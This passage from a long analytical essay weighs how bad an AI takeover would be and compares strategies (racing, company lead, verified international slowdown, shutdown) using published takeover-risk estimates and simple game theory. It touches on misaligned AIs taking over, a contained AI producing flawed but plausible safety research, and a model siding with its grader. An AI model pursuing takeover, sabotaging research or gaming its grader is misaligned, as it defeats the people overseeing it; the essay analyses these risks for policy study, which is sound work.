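Greenblatt claims that moderate disagreements about these numbers shouldn't change what people do very much, because survivors of a takeover would still be powerless and the future would probably be much worse. He counts as moderate even disagreements over whether a takeover would kill 25% or 90% of people in expectation, or whether the chance of extinction is 10% or 90%.

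This is right for people who care mainly about the long-run future. Christiano reaches a similar conclusion, but partly because he finds the probability of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%.

It is less clearly right for people who care mainly about those alive today. A commenter on Soares's post argues that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. Telling them that death is almost certain would therefore mislead them if it were false. Soares doubts that most people would keep these priorities after thinking about it. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, about 80% of 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom. The sample was tiny and self-selected, but it came mostly from a forum where people often discuss the long-run future.

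Whether a policy is worthwhile can depend on how many people a takeover would kill. For example, a hypothetical policy might lower the risk of takeover by ten percentage points but add a 10% risk of a war that kills half of humanity. The added risk of war means expected deaths of 5% of humanity. If a takeover would kill 25% of people, the policy prevents expected deaths of only 2.5%, so it causes more expected deaths than it prevents. If a takeover would kill 90%, the policy prevents 9% and is worthwhile. At Greenblatt's figure of 50%, the two effects are equal. Someone who cares mainly about the long-run future, and who expects humanity to recover from the war, would choose the policy in all three cases.

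## How bad each outcome would be

Deaths are only one measure of severity, and the ranking of outcomes depends on which measure people use. Three scales cover most of the disagreement:

- Deaths: the share of people now alive whom the outcome kills.
- Present welfare: how much people now alive lose, compared with the lives they could have had if AI had gone well. This includes years lost to early death, but also oppression, poverty and benefits that never arrive, such as cures.
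- Long-run value: the share of the whole future's value that is lost, counting everyone who might ever live.

The table scores five outcomes on these scales. The numbers are invented, and the long-run column reuses the severities from the first section where possible.

| Outcome | Deaths | Present welfare lost | Long-run value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster that kills a tenth of humanity | 10% | 15% | 5% |
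| AI arrives forty years late, with no disaster | 0% | 30% | almost 0% |
| Permanent disempowerment in comfort | 0% | 10% | 60% |
| Takeover that kills half of humanity | 50% | 75% | 80% |
| Extinction | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Takeover and extinction are the worst outcomes on every scale, but the ranking of the other three depends on the scale. Of those three, the disaster causes the most deaths, the delay does the most harm to present welfare, and the disempowerment reduces long-run value the most.

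The scales also differ in how much survivors matter. In the earlier example of a 20% takeover risk, the survival of half of humanity halved the expected deaths to 800 million. At the table's severity of 80%, the expected long-run loss is 16% of the future's value, compared with about 20% for the same risk of extinction. Someone who thinks that survivors without control have lost nearly everything would put the loss from takeover at almost 20% too.

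### Bostrom's case for putting existential risk first

People could give each scale some weight, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that the long-run future outweighs everything else. His argument goes roughly as follows:

- If humanity survives, it could last for billions of years and settle other star systems. Nearly all the people who could ever live would then live in the future.
- A good life is worth the same whenever somebody lives it, and more good lives are better than fewer.
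- A chance of a good outcome is worth its probability times its value.
- An existential catastrophe loses nearly all of this future for good, whereas a delay loses only a small part of it.
- People today can change the probability of such a catastrophe, and nothing else they do affects the long-run future nearly as much.
- Anyone trying to do the most good impartially should therefore reduce existential risk before anything else.

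*Existential risk*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, quotes Bostrom's estimate that lowering the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. A billion-year future is enough to give that figure, because 1% of a billion is 10 million.

Someone who thinks that failing to create a happy person harms nobody will reject the premise about more good lives and care mostly about deaths and present welfare. Multiplying tiny probabilities by huge values also causes problems, discussed later. Even some people who accept both premises object to Bostrom's conclusion.

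### If the danger never ends

David Thorstad, the philosopher with the lowest estimate among the reviewers of Carlsmith's report, argues in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that a high level of existential risk makes reducing it less valuable. In his simplest model, each century of human existence has the same value, *v*, and humanity has the same chance, *r*, of going extinct in each century. The expected value of the future is then

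*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Suppose people halve this century's risk but cannot change the risk in later centuries. If the risk is 20%, halving it raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points. Surviving the century is worth *v*/*r*, or five centuries, so the reduction is worth half a century. If the risk is 2%, the chance of survival rises by one percentage point, but survival is worth fifty centuries, so the reduction is again worth half a century. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century.

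More generous assumptions help less than one might expect. If the risk stays at 20%, cutting it by a tenth in every future century is worth five-ninths as much as the present century. Thorstad also considers value that grows with the square of time, so the tenth century from now is worth a hundred times as much as this one. Cutting only this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 4.5 times as much as the present century if the risk is 20%, but almost 50,000 times as much if it is 0.2%.

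The usual reply is that the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and then falls to 0.1%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, the same cut is worth only 0.4 centuries, because humanity would probably die out before the risk fell.

Thorstad doubts that the danger will end so soon, because new technology created most of it and future technology will be more powerful. Hopes that humanity will become wiser are vague. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, richer societies spend enough on safety to drive the risk towards zero. But the risk in the model comes from consumption, whereas the people most worried about extinction blame technology. The model also assumes that societies divide their resources optimally between safety and consumption.

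Thorstad leaves open whether AI could end the danger, for example by putting civilisation under a single entity that can manage other risks. If AI did this within a century and risk then fell to 0.1% per century, cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth would be worth 20 centuries. But such an entity would need enormous power, which is itself dangerous.

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that Thorstad's conclusion requires near-certainty that the risk will never fall close to zero. Suppose the dangerous period lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to one in a million per century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would then be worth about 16,000 centuries, so even a 1% chance of this scenario adds 160 centuries to the expected value. This argument seems right for anyone willing to multiply small probabilities by large values, as Bostrom is.

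Thorstad's objection also matters less to a comparison of AI strategies than to the case for working on existential risk at all. If every strategy leaves the same later risks, those risks reduce each one's long-run value by the same factor and don't change the ranking. They can change a decision if someone is weighing the long run against people alive now, or if one strategy leaves the world safer afterwards than another.

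### If survival is only a small part of success

In *Better Futures*, a series of essays written partly with Fin Moorhouse, William MacAskill (2025) disputes the premise that avoiding catastrophe matters far more than anything else. He calls the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century "Surviving", and the expected value of the future if we avoid that loss "Flourishing". The expected value of the future is roughly the product of the two. A value of 100% means a future as good as humanity would get if things went exceptionally well.

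MacAskill's example uses 80% for Surviving and 10% for Flourishing, which are close to his own views. Removing all the risk of catastrophe would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the value of the best feasible future. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would add 2%, the same as removing all the risk.

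The 10% is low because MacAskill and Moorhouse think a really good future is a narrow target. A society could be free, rich and happy by today's standards and still waste most of its potential, perhaps by treating digital minds badly or settling space under bad rules. In one of their models, the value of a future is the product of several factors, so failing badly at one can make the total very low. Moderate shortfalls also compound, so seven factors at 70% each give only 8%. A world with a low percentage doesn't have to be bleak. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse points out that even our own world with all harm and pain removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible.

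If humans would fall far short of the best feasible future, the gap between aligned and misaligned AI is smaller than it looks. Suppose a human-run future would have 10% of the best feasible value and an AI-run future 2%. A takeover would then lose 8% of the best feasible value, rather than the 98% it would lose if humans achieved all of it. The 8% loss is still four-fifths of what humanity could otherwise expect, so if two strategies differ only in takeover risk, the safer one remains better.

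The ranking can change if the strategies also lead to different human futures. In an invented example, a cautious but authoritarian strategy has a 10% risk of AI takeover and otherwise leads to a future worth 10%, while a more open strategy has a 20% risk and otherwise leads to a future worth 15%. If AI-run futures are worth 2%, the open strategy has a higher expected value (12.4%, compared with 9.2%) despite doubling the risk of takeover.

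In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi describe a similar conflict, in which a world government would remove a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism but make the future permanently 5% less valuable. Someone who only minimised existential risk would choose the world government, even though it would lose about five times as much value as it saved.

Bostrom's rule would still work if nearly every future were either almost worthless or almost ideal. That could be true if any decent society eventually found out what is good and acted on it. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might find out what is good and not care. Groups with different values might also divide up the galaxy, which would make the future partly good. These are convincing reasons to expect futures of middling value, but they don't show that the average value is 10% rather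 than 50%.

The ratio of 36 also compares complete solutions to two problems, and nobody can solve either completely. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) accepts that if the case for improving surviving futures fails, the reason is probably that too little can be done to improve them. A company can invest in alignment research by itself, whereas rights for AIs or rules for space usually need new laws, and often international agreement.

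The same supplement argues that preventing a catastrophe may save a worse-than-average future. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. On average, the risk is 20% and the future is worth 10%. But if someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that they live in the badly run world. The future they save is therefore worth only 1.9% on average.

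### Below extinction

Some futures could be worse than no future at all, for example if they contained enormous suffering. They would score more than 100% in the long-run column. MacAskill estimates that suffering should count about 4 to 10 times as much as happiness. If a future contained as much suffering as a good one would have contained happiness, ending up there instead would lose between 500% and 1,100% of the good future's value. A 1% chance of that future would then be as bad as a 5–11% chance of extinction.

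*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* criticizes the multi-factor model for leaving out futures with negative value, since multiplying positive numbers can never give a negative one. This omission is serious because if futures in which humanity survives were bad on average, preventing extinction would do harm. In Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi themselves argue that there is almost certainly no limit to how bad a future can be, even if there is one to how good it can be. MacAskill expects terrible futures to be less common than missed opportunities and thinks they are hard to prevent, so he currently gives higher priority to making good futures better, though he is far from certain about this.

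A takeover could be worse than extinction even if nobody suffered. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. If none did, he thinks there is about an even chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. Together, these guesses leave at most about a one in four chance that nobody would replace us. A misaligned AI could stop any successor from using that space by filling it with something worthless. This is extremely speculative, but it means that extinction caused by an expanding AI may be much worse in the long run than extinction caused by a pandemic.

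### Could a future run by AIs be good?

An AI takeover would probably leave a civilisation behind, so its long-run severity depends on how valuable that civilisation would be. One premise of the argument examined in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* is that misaligned AIs would want something about as bad as an empty universe. One reason given is the point, discussed earlier, that even values close to human ones can lead to terrible results.

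*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues, in contrast, that unaligned AIs might be conscious and have lives worth living. If they would be about as likely to create value as humans with aligned AIs, preventing a takeover could be neutral for someone who wants to maximise total happiness. The argument would be much weaker if alignment made future minds more likely to be conscious.

The value of a future run by AIs depends on more than whether they are conscious. A conscious AI might be miserable, or might spend nearly all its resources on things that have no experiences. But nobody knows enough to assume that every AI-run future is worth nothing, so an estimate of the long-run loss should allow for some good ones. The harm to present people, who could lose their lives or their freedom, would be just as great even if AIs were certain to flourish.

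### When people use AI to seize power

Successful alignment can also lead to a bad future, since an obedient AI would help an owner who wanted to take over the world. In the past, dictators died and their successors often changed course. A ruler with very advanced AI could train a system to enforce a constitution, store copies of it in many places, and periodically reload the original to check that the working copies hadn't changed. MacAskill thinks such a regime could last indefinitely.

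In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover. Developers reward AIs for being kind and honest and can monitor them closely, whereas evolution often favoured selfishness in humans. An AI that had taken over would not be typical, but training might still have given it fairly good values while failing to make it obedient. A person who had taken over would probably be unusually ruthless, and might be sadistic or vengeful. Those traits could lead to futures worse than extinction, and Davidson thinks they are less likely in AIs.

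There are also good reasons to prefer a human takeover. Most people value love, friendship and happiness, while an AI's values could be much stranger. A rich, secure ruler would have less reason to mistreat anyone and could help people while giving up very little. Davidson also accepts that future AIs may get most of their training on automated tasks that reward success instead of kindness. The o3 experiments described earlier make this more worrying, because the later snapshot sided more with its grader. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalls that several people had already considered the question and concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation.

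A comparison of strategies has to score AI takeover and permanent human dictatorship on the same scale, because reducing the risk of one can increase the risk of the other. For example, putting all the most advanced AI into one government project might prevent a careless race, but it would also give a few people a chance to seize power. Suppose racing carries a 30% risk of AI takeover and a 2% risk of permanent human dictatorship, while the single project carries risks of 20% and 15%. If an AI takeover means losing 80% of the future's value, the expected loss from takeover alone is 24% for racing and 16% for the project.

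If a dictatorship would also lose 80%, the totals are 25.6% for racing and 28% for the project, so racing is better. The two strategies tie if a dictatorship would lose about 62%. Someone who counted only deaths would still prefer the project if the dictator seized power without killing many people, however bad the dictatorship was.

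## How much risk remains under each strategy

The last example used invented risks for racing and for a single government project. Ryan Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project have published estimates of takeover risk under a range of strategies. Both think a verified international slowdown would be much safer than racing but would still leave a substantial risk, often as high as one in four.

### Five levels of effort

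In October 2025, Greenblatt sorted possible futures by how hard people with power would try to prevent an AI takeover. More political will means more time for safety work. Under Plan A, strong international cooperation provides about ten years. Plans B and C are the two versions of the lead-time strategy. The US government secures the lead in Plan B, and a single company uses its own lead in Plan C. Under Plan D, there is no such lead, and a small team inside the company uses limited computing power to try to get useful safety research out of the AIs while everyone else races. Under Plan E, almost nobody makes a dedicated effort.

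His estimates of takeover risk range from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E, with Plan D at about 45%. These figures imply that what people do matters more than any fixed fact about AI, since the same technology is about ten times as dangerous under Plan E as under Plan A.

Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, who started the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, have since drafted a roadmap for Plan C, which *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* restates. Under this plan, the company keeps improving its models until they can do all further AI research and safety research themselves. It then stops, uses most of its lead to work on making those models trustworthy, and hands research and strategy over to them. It has to keep some of the lead because the AIs will then have to deal with less careful competitors.

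The roadmap assumes that a responsible company is one to twelve months ahead and that its leaders would accept a delay of several months. Even then, it describes takeover as arguably the most likely outcome.

### The 2026 comparison

*AI 2040* has a similar list of plans, and Greenblatt is one of its six authors. Another, Eli Lifland, estimated how each plan would turn out if attempted from early 2029. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reproduces his results. The table below converts his estimated chances of avoiding a takeover into the risk of one. Its last column gives the range of odds from five of the six authors.

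| Plan | What happens | Time from automated coding to AI that could take over | Takeover risk | Chance of a great future | Odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Verified international slowdown with open research | 6 years | 28% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | The US sabotages China's AI programme and spends the longer lead on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Domestic regulation buys at least two months | 1.5 years | 55% | 25% | 8–25% |
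| C | The leading company slows down by at least a month | 1.1 years | 60% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D | Companies race at nearly full speed, with at least 1% of resources for safety | 1 year | 75% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland has little confidence in the exact numbers, but he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. He expects Plan A to provide a million years of safety researchers' work, 5,000 times the 200 years under Plan D, yet this removes less than two-thirds of the risk. This makes sense if much of the remaining danger comes from bad decisions or a broken agreement, which more research can't fully prevent.

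The plans also differ in what happens if there is no takeover. Assuming that a takeover rules out a great future, Plan A leads to a great future in 58% of the cases without a takeover (42 out of 72), and Plan D in 40% (10 out of 25). This is another reason to prefer Plan A to Plan D for anyone who also wants to avoid dictatorship or wasted potential.

Individual estimates of takeover risk under Plan A are fairly close, ranging from 19% to 30%. Under Plan D they range from 45% (Greenblatt) to 90% (Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's executive director). The estimates differ most under Plan C. Larsen and Kokotajlo put the risk at roughly 70%, Lifland and Romeo Dean at about 50%, Brendan Halstead at about a third, and Greenblatt at about 20%. The roadmap's pessimistic sentence about takeover evidently fits Larsen's view better than Greenblatt's.

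The authors disagree more about whether a few months would be enough than about whether a decade would help. They spent a year developing Plan A together, so their agreement on it is weaker evidence than six independent estimates would be.

### How the slowdown would work

In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview from July 2026, Kokotajlo explains the four principles behind Plan A:

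- Governments forbid companies to let AI improve AI at runaway speed, so progress continues at something like its historical pace.
- Companies publish how they train their most advanced models, including their alignment methods. Customers' use of the models stays private.
- Companies in many countries catch up with the leaders, so no single project gets an overwhelming advantage.
- Progress in computing power stays reversible. If the agreement fails, the parties destroy the data centres built since it began.

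In the scenario, the US proposes the agreement in 2029 and China accepts. Companies declare their large purchases of AI chips, and each country sends inspectors to the other's data centres. Both sides stop all new training runs while they install devices that would detect such runs. By the end of the year, each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of the world's AI computing power.

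Training restarts in 2030. Governments stop it again around 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field. The hope is that AIs at that level can do alignment research quickly but are still weak enough for people to contain if they turn out to be misaligned. Operators keep them in secured data centres, and AIs from other companies monitor them. Development of superintelligence resumes in 2040, after researchers have learned to make AIs they can trust. If they haven't by then, the pause can continue indefinitely.

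Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve alignment by themselves in a decade. He thinks a billion trustworthy AIs, each working a hundred times as fast as a person, might do it in a few years. The plan therefore depends on getting honest work out of AIs before anyone knows how to guarantee their honesty. Containment makes this less dangerous, but a misaligned AI could still produce flawed research that looks sound.

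Even if governments carry out Plan A, Kokotajlo expects about a 15% chance of total catastrophe, a risk he compares to Russian roulette. He thinks the most likely failure is that regulators approve an AI they wrongly believe to be safe, probably in the early years, when they have the least experience. The second most likely is that the agreement breaks down, perhaps because of a war over Taiwan. Countries would then race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before, so the plan requires that countries be able to destroy the new data centres.

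The AI Futures Project has also tried the plan in role-playing exercises. In about ten of its roughly 100 games, the players began with an informal US–China agreement on something like Plan A. These games went much better on average than the others, but some still ended badly. In about two, governments limited computing power without making research transparent, so they learned little about alignment. A new US administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AIs took over. In another game, alignment succeeded, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with China's leader.

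These games can't measure the risk of takeover, because a player often decides whether the AIs are aligned. They are more useful for finding political failures, such as a pause that produces no safety research and leaves the next government with the same problem and more computing power.

### Slowdown or shutdown

If slowing down is safer than racing, stopping might be safer still. Barnett and Scher reach that conclusion, and of their four MIRI scenarios they find only the off switch and halt acceptable. *AI 2040* calls the shutdown option Plan S. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one co-author says Plan S might even be better than Plan A.

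Kokotajlo's main objection is that a shutdown would probably end before anyone had solved alignment. During a shutdown, alignment researchers have only weak AI systems to study and to help them. When the shutdown collapses, the race restarts with less safety research completed than a slowdown would have produced. Hamamoto reports the view that even a well-run shutdown would plausibly collapse within a decade or so.

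In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, uses arms control agreements as precedents. The START and New START treaties between the US and Russia lasted for decades before Russia's war in Ukraine led to their suspension in 2023, and New START expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. This record supports planning for the collapse of an agreement, but it doesn't clearly favour the slowdown over a shutdown, since a shutdown that lasted as long as the START treaties would outlast Plan A.

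Two other limits are harder to remove by negotiation. Alexander reports an estimate that inspectors could miss about 1.5% of existing chips, and that a government secretly using them could gain a decisive advantage after somewhat more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms would also keep reducing the amount of hardware a dangerous AI needs. Once a university computing cluster is enough, neither side could be sure the other is complying. Kokotajlo adds that under a slowdown the open projects can move just fast enough to stay ahead of a secret one, whereas under a shutdown the secret project would eventually overtake everyone.

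The shutdown has the advantage of being simpler. Regulators only have to check that nobody is training a new model, so they have fewer chances to make the mistake Kokotajlo fears most under Plan A, which is approving the wrong model.

A rough calculation shows how durable a shutdown would have to be. Suppose one that lasted long enough would leave a 5% risk of takeover (an invented figure), while one that collapsed would return the world to Lifland's 75% for racing. If *h* is the chance that it lasts long enough, the shutdown is safer than his 28% for Plan A when

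5% × *h* + 75% × (1 − *h*) < 28%

which requires *h* to be above 67%. If the world had learned enough in the meantime to lower the risk after a collapse to 60%, a 58% chance would do. Kokotajlo says he might switch to the shutdown if he became convinced that such agreements could last for decades, or that governments would find a shutdown easier to agree on and maintain.

Some critics think Plan A controls the wrong thing. One commenter on the announcement expects researchers to discover and publish a learning algorithm so efficient that it makes AI superhuman on modest hardware. Inspecting giant data centres would then achieve little, so the commenter wants to restrict the spread of research instead. The Plan A team replies that the plan does try to slow algorithmic progress, by steering companies towards larger training runs. They also think secrecy would make it harder for the public to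 judge whether a system is safe.

Tom Davidson of Forethought has proposed letting software improve while limiting new data centres, which is nearly the reverse of Plan A's approach. A later race would then start with less hardware and go more slowly. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative. He prefers to let hardware grow because people can destroy a data centre but can't uninvent an algorithm, and because a safe method might need ten times as much computing power as an unsafe one. His version depends more on governments actually destroying their most valuable infrastructure in a crisis, since Davidson's would leave less to destroy.

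Governments wouldn't have to settle all this before acting, because the slowdown and the shutdown both begin with finding the chips and halting new training runs. They diverge later, when governments decide whether to build more data centres and whether to let training restart.

### Why the percentages don't line up

These figures can't be compared directly to find the safest plan, because they cover different outcomes. Greenblatt and Lifland estimate the chance of a misaligned takeover, Kokotajlo's 15% is for "total catastrophe", and Barnett and Scher also worry about war and misuse. Kokotajlo's figure is lower than any of the authors' estimates of takeover alone under Plan A, including his own. He may not count every takeover that people survive as a total catastrophe, or he may have had a better-run version of the plan in mind.

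Assumptions about execution can change an estimate a lot. Greenblatt's 7% for Plan A in 2025 assumes nearly ideal execution, and his figure for the version in *AI 2040* is 19%. Lifland's median across good and bad versions of Plan C is 60%, but his estimate for the scenario's version is about 50%. Since one person's estimate for a plan can move by ten points, a ten-point gap between two people means little.

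The plans also have different starting dates and boundaries. Lifland's estimates assume an attempt starting in early 2029, so they don't give the risk of an agreement reached after AI research has been automated for a year. In 2025, Plan C meant a lead of two to nine months, but in Lifland's table it includes slowdowns as short as one month. Barnett and Scher's halt has no percentage to compare with Lifland's 28%.

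When one author estimates the remaining risk under several plans, the difference between two of the estimates is more trustworthy than either estimate alone. The same is true of the ratings from experts who assessed AI risks with and without mitigations.

### Where more effort helps most

The safest plan isn't necessarily the one to work on. The earlier calculation of marginal effects used invented figures, which Greenblatt's estimates can replace. He gives Plan D a 28% chance of happening and puts the takeover risk at 45% under Plan D and 19% under Plan A. Moving one percentage point of probability from D to A therefore lowers the total risk by 0.01 × (45 − 19), or 0.26 points. Lowering the risk under Plan D by one point reduces the total by 0.28 points. These effects are almost equal, so the choice depends on which change takes less effort.

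Greenblatt favoured work on Plans C and D in 2025, and his newer figures help explain why. Much of the same technical work would be useful under C, C+ and D. If C and C+ each have a 15% chance, which is within the estimated ranges, a method that cut the risk under all three plans by one percentage point would lower total risk by 0.58 points. A campaign for Plan A would have to shift 2.2 points of probability to that plan to achieve the same reduction. Work that is useful only under Plan A would lower total risk much less. Even if Plan A has a 15% chance, the top of its estimated range, cutting the risk under it by one point would lower total risk by only 0.15 points.

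Greenblatt puts the risk under C at about 20%, so a shift from D to C would also reduce risk nearly as much as a shift from D to A. The one-point gap between A and C probably comes partly from different assumptions about execution. But if the gap is even roughly right, persuading the leaders of one company to use their lead to work on safety would bring most of the benefit of a treaty. This fits his emphasis on the people who work at AI companies and run them.

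Lifland's figures support the opposite conclusion. Moving one percentage point of probability from D to C reduces his estimate of total risk by 0.15 points, while moving it from D to A reduces it by 0.47, about three times as much. Someone with his views should be willing to work for a treaty even if its odds of success are much lower.

The case for a treaty looks stronger still on Kokotajlo's figures. He puts the risk under Plan D at 90% and the probability of Plan D at 30%. Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A lowers total risk by 0.60 to 0.71 points, depending on where his estimate of the risk under Plan A lies in the authors' range. Cutting the risk under Plan D by one point lowers total risk by 0.30 points. He therefore seems to have at least twice as much reason as Greenblatt to put politics first.

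But this comparison assumes that technical work removes the same number of points whatever the risk is. If it removes a tenth of the risk instead, that is 1.3 points on Greenblatt's figures and 2.7 on Kokotajlo's. To match that, a campaign would have to move 4.8 points of probability on Greenblatt's figures and between 3.8 and 4.5 on Kokotajlo's, so Greenblatt and Kokotajlo would have nearly the same priorities. Their more important disagreement is about how much safety work can achieve during a race. Kokotajlo thinks a few months are nowhere near enough to solve alignment. If he is right, technical work may not remove even a tenth of the risk under Plan D.

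Greenblatt's priorities could also reverse if political will turned out to be easy to shift. A campaign that raised the chance of Plan A from 5% to 10% by making Plan D less likely would lower his estimate of total risk by 1.3 points, as much as cutting the risk under Plan D from 45% to about 40%. If the campaign made Plan C less likely instead, his estimate would hardly change.

This arithmetic may exaggerate the value of such campaigns. Plan A's estimated risk is low partly because the plan is most likely to happen where governments are competent and take the danger seriously. A government that signs reluctantly, after heavy lobbying, might run the plan badly. Moving that world from Plan D to Plan A would then reduce risk by less than the difference between the two averages, unless the campaign also made the government more competent.

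### Could governments agree on it?

Estimates of Plan A's feasibility are low and unstable. 80,000 Hours reports that the authors give Plan A "or something like it" a 5–20% chance, while the range in Hamamoto's table is 3–15%. The looser wording may explain some of the difference. Kokotajlo had also changed his estimate by the time he discussed the plan with Lawfare. All five authors who gave odds consider Plan D the most likely outcome.

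Inspection is probably the hardest thing to agree on. In the stories of Plans B and C, the US and China fail to make a deal because the US won't let Chinese inspectors into American data centres. A government accepting foreign inspectors would therefore be much better evidence for Plan A than a government only expressing concern about AI.

Most of the encouraging signs from 2026 are of the weaker kind. After the July letter from AI company employees, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. On September 30, Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee that leading companies spend about half their computing power on AI research and development, and that cutting this to roughly 10% would slow the race significantly. Support from inside the industry makes regulation seem more plausible, but none of this commits a government to anything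 or settles who would inspect whom.

Kokotajlo himself considers a major deal with China unlikely, and thinks complete research transparency is probably the least likely part of the plan. He also says people in Washington know what is politically possible now but are bad at predicting what will be possible after a few more years of AI progress. This is a good reason to be very uncertain about feasibility, though a sudden political change could produce Plan B as easily as Plan A.

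There may also be too little time. Alexander expects the monitoring technology to take one or two years to get ready. The agreement should start before AI research is fully automated, but in the scenario it starts in 2029, and Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance that full automation will happen by the end of 2028.

Partly for this reason, he now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to match it. This would take effect sooner, and he expects China to take an offer more seriously from a country that has already restricted itself. It might also slow China, whose progress depends partly on American models, though how rivals would respond is a large separate question. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project suggested several possible rules, such as requiring companies to reserve perhaps 70% of their computing power for outside customers, or to automate AI research only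 with models at least nine months old.

Domestic rules of this kind correspond roughly to Plan C+, which the paper rates as about as likely as Plan A or somewhat more likely. On Lifland's figures, these rules would lower the takeover risk from 75% under racing to 55%. A verified slowdown would lower it further, to 28%, but would require an agreement with China.

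## How rivals' choices change the comparison

All these estimates of takeover risk depend on what other developers do. A company that spends six months on safety work lowers the risk if its rivals wait too, or if it is still ahead afterwards. If a careless rival overtakes it, the pause may raise the risk. Lifland's 60% estimate for Plan C therefore depends partly on a forecast of how the leading company's competitors will behave.

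In an invented example, the takeover risk is 55% if the US and China both race and 25% if both slow down. It is 60% if the US slows down alone, because the less careful project then wins. If China is sure to race whenever the US does, a US slowdown lowers the risk as long as the chance that China follows is more than one in seven. But the US government might still race even if China were much more likely than that to follow, because it also cares about who wins.

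Game theorists handle this by giving each side a payoff for every combination of choices. They look for stable combinations, in which neither side would gain by changing only its own choice. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) started this line of work on AI. In its model, teams can give up speed for safety, and the winner's safety level determines the chance of a disaster.

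In one model, two teams have random capabilities between 0 and 1, and both consider defeat as bad as a disaster. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, it is 80%. With two teams that mind defeat only half as much, it is zero. If the two teams consider defeat as bad as a disaster but know each other's capabilities, the chance rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions. One weakness of the model is that bitter enemies don't care whether they lose the race or everyone dies. In later models, a catastrophe can be much worse than defeat.

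### When restraint is the best reply

Many people describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026), a philosophy teacher argues that the description is wrong unless the risk is fairly low. The model has four basic payoffs:

- *W* for building an aligned superintelligence first
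- −*W* for losing to a rival that builds one
- −*D* for both sides if the winner loses control of its AI
- 0 for both sides if nobody builds superintelligence

The winner loses control with probability *q*, whether one side races or both do. If both race, each is equally likely to win. The table gives the expected payoff for the side choosing the row.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
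| Hold back | 0 | −(1 − *q*)*W* − *qD* |
| Race | (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD* | −*qD* |

If the rival races, racing is always better. It improves the payoff by (1 − *q*)*W*, and the expected loss from catastrophe is the same either way. If the rival holds back, racing is better only when (1 − *q*)*W* is greater than *qD*, which means

*q* < *W*/(*W* + *D*)

Below this threshold the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above it, each side does best to hold back if the other does, and the game is a "stag hunt", named after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together. Both sides holding back is then a stable outcome, but so is both sides racing.

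For example, if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. With *W* = 1 and *D* = 9, the payoffs on either side of it are:

| Outcome for one side | 5% risk | 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Both race | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| It holds back alone | −1.40 | −2.60 |

At 5%, a side gains by breaking an agreement to hold back. At 20%, it loses.

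The philosopher was partly replying to Hunter Ash, who thinks nuclear deterrence is a bad comparison because a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, while people worried about AI think building a superintelligence is the same act as "firing" it. Ash concluded that an agreement can't hold unless p(doom) is well above 50%. In this model, the threshold is 50% only if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good. If a catastrophe is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%.

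A commenter pointed out that the ratio could also go the other way. A leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might see winning as the difference between dying and living almost forever. If winning were twice as good as a catastrophe is bad, the threshold would be 67%.

Even above the threshold, a side should hold back only if it thinks the probability that its rival will do so is at least (1 − *q*)*W*/(*qD*). In the example, that is 44% when the risk is 20%, but 81% when the risk is 12%. An agreement would therefore need almost perfect trust when the risk is close to the threshold.

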